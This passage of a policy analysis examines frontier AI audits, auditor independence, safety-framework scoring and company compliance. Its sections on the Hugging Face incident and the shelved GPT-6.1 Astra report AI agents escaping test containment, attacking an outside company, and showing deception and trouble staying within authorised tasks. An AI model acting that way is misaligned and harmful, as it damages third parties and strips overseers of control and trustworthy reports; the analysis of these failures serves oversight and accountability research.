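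Accreditation would make it harder for incompetent firms to enter the market, and accreditors can already apply the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006. California's designation scheme would have a similar effect. But an accredited auditor still wants its client to hire it again, so accreditation works best together with changes to who chooses and pays the auditor.

Rotating auditors gives each one less time to grow comfortable with a developer, but a new team may need months to understand the company's models and monitoring. If only three firms were competent, each would also expect to return to the same client before long. Changing only the lead auditor would preserve more knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep its client.

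Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to assign and pay auditors. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, they would have to contribute a total of $6 million a year. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering SB 315, so the state has a way to collect such payments. Pooled funding is the most promising remedy for commercial pressure because a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. But the public body would need enough expertise to choose auditors well and enough independence to resist lobbying.

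Governments could instead employ the auditors. Public auditors would not depend on developers for income, and those with security clearance could use classified intelligence about attackers. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. However, a government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may also dislike unfavorable findings, and officials can replace a public auditor's leaders or cut its budget.

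Public bodies face the same shortage of skilled people. *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) describes a finding that Virginia needs more expertise even to regulate its own use of AI and draft AI laws. It therefore seems more realistic for most states to control who selects and pays private auditors, and to employ a smaller group of public experts who can read the unredacted reports and repeat the most important tests.

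## Do developers do what their policies say?

Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from companies' own publications, journalists and lawsuits. Some of this evidence is about how well a policy is written, some is about what the company did, and a little is about whether anyone was safer as a result. Companies can ignore strong policies, and they can cause harm even when they follow their policies faithfully.

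### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers (six academics and the founder of the advocacy group Encode) graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows three of the six areas.

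| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but its table gives a C. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just under the 2.3 for a C+, so the C seems right.

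The framework grade reflects what a company has written, the risk assessment grade reflects the tests it has run, and the current harms grade reflects results such as benchmark scores and reported incidents. If an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, the correlation between the framework grades and the current harms grades is about 0.7. This is weak evidence that good frameworks prevent harm, because there are only nine companies and the same panel graded both areas. Careful companies may also do better at everything.

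Companies with published safety frameworks don't always get better grades for current harms. Meta has one but got a D-, partly because of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and got a C-. Safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, so Meta could follow its own and still harm children.

The reviewers also noted that no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some tests only after its staff were already using the model widely. These are weaknesses, but they don't necessarily break a promise. The reviewers' comments on whistleblowing come closer to showing a gap between policy and practice. They judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did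 not match their policies, and criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies said, so it assumed that their official reports were truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It did not try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. The overall grade is therefore an informed opinion about a company's approach to safety, and a company could get a C without having broken any commitment.

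### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only the frameworks' wording. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8.

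The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These scores depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' research and other practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

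A company can score high without having strict rules, because it gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Vague promises lower the score but are hard to break, so a company with a low score may still follow its own rules.

### Promises that outsiders could check

Some promises are simple enough for outsiders to check. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. SaferAI's researchers name six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral may have given one to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish.

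xAI had a framework but did not follow all of it. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, but xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published the following month.

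The 2023 White House commitments are harder to check because they are vaguer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the commitments' own words to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into cybersecurity practices, detection of insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024.

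The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the top six. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may have done so. Companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and details could help an attacker. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have little to protect. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could still disclose more without harming their security or business, which seems right. For instance, a company could confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining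 how it works.

A high score also doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour because of the commitments, since it might have tested its models anyway. It is only weak evidence of how well the company does the work. OpenAI had the best score, but its models attacked another company about a year and a half after the researchers' cut-off date.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. 凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI would not release it.

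This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a launch at OpenAI, even when the launch is only weeks away and competitors are releasing models. It is weaker evidence that the published Preparedness Framework stopped the launch, because the framework has no capability threshold for deception. "Company standards" could include unpublished rules, which OpenAI could relax without telling anyone.

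The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, so it is impossible to tell whether the company would have done the same in the spring. Other signs suggest that it has become stricter since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, though it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month.

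### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the systems around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

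California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

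*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two employees had raised the alarm months before the attack, according to a New York Times report based on their emails to top executives and excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company took no extra precautions.

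OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and they got around controls meant to isolate them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed findings. OpenAI published its main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August with a technical report and a link to a separate investigation by METR.

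Reducing safeguards is a normal part of such a test, but it makes containment and monitoring more important, and both failed. Other companies' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, which supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread but does not excuse ignoring a specific warning.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its published framework. The framework commits the company to investigating employees' concerns about possible violations, and telling them that the tests must go ahead is not an investigation. But the emails may not have alleged a violation, and the company may have done more than the newspaper learned. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development only of models that reach its Critical threshold, and the company first reported evidence of such a model in August, after the attack. OpenAI may therefore have complied with its published thresholds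 and still lost control of its models. If so, the incident supports better rules on internal testing more than stricter enforcement of the existing ones.

The state's claim about "internal policies" may refer to documents that OpenAI has not published. No court has yet tested it.

### Two alleged breaches of SB 53

The title page of California's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One reason may be that the older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, but the state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

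The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first accusation, made in February. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, in models with this rating. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

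OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

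OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, but a framework doesn't constrain a release much if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of that release. OpenAI could have amended the framework first and published its reasons, as SB 53 requires for a material change. In its defence, OpenAI had applied the High rating as a precaution. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

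The second accusation came in September and concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In the framework, OpenAI commits to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after the framework was published.

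OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as its main policy. According to the Midas Project, the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so the published results are a partial answer at best and could not replace the missing tier.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If its framework commits it only to assigning tiers, an internal record would be enough, although SB 53 separately requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. An auditor could quickly resolve much of this by asking for the tier records and checking their dates, but outsiders can't do that. Neither accusation appears to have led to a public ruling. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

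### What New York's hiring law shows about compulsory audits

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

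The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group of candidates. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a low ratio. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law, because the employer may not have used such tools or may have decided that its tools fell outside the law's definition.

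The city's enforcement may also have missed violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a published audit can miss bias. For tools that score candidates, the city chose to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure is unreliable. If half of each group scores above the median of 50, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top half of group A all score 90 and the top half of group B all score 60, an employer who interviews only candidates scoring above 80 will interview nobody from group B.

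The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits, also list the reliability of the data as a problem.

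Few employers have published audits under New York's law, but frontier developers probably will under Illinois's. New York's law applies to employers across a huge city, while Illinois's will apply to a handful of well-known companies. If one of them published no audit, journalists and rivals would notice within weeks. Illinois's maximum fine is also far higher. Self-assessed coverage could still be a problem for companies close to the computing threshold.

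The Comptroller's findings are a more serious warning for the states. An enforcement office without technical staff may accept a company's account at face value, and a frontier audit involves much harder questions than whether a web page contains a report. The measures are also likely to be weaker. New York at least told auditors which ratios to calculate, whereas Illinois asks them to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a framework the developer wrote itself.

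The studies of Local Law 144 mostly cover publication, enforcement and method, and do not establish whether hiring became fairer. Researchers will face the same difficulty with frontier audits. A biased hiring tool makes thousands of decisions that researchers could compare before and after an audit, but catastrophes are so rare that years without one would be little evidence of whether frontier audits had helped.
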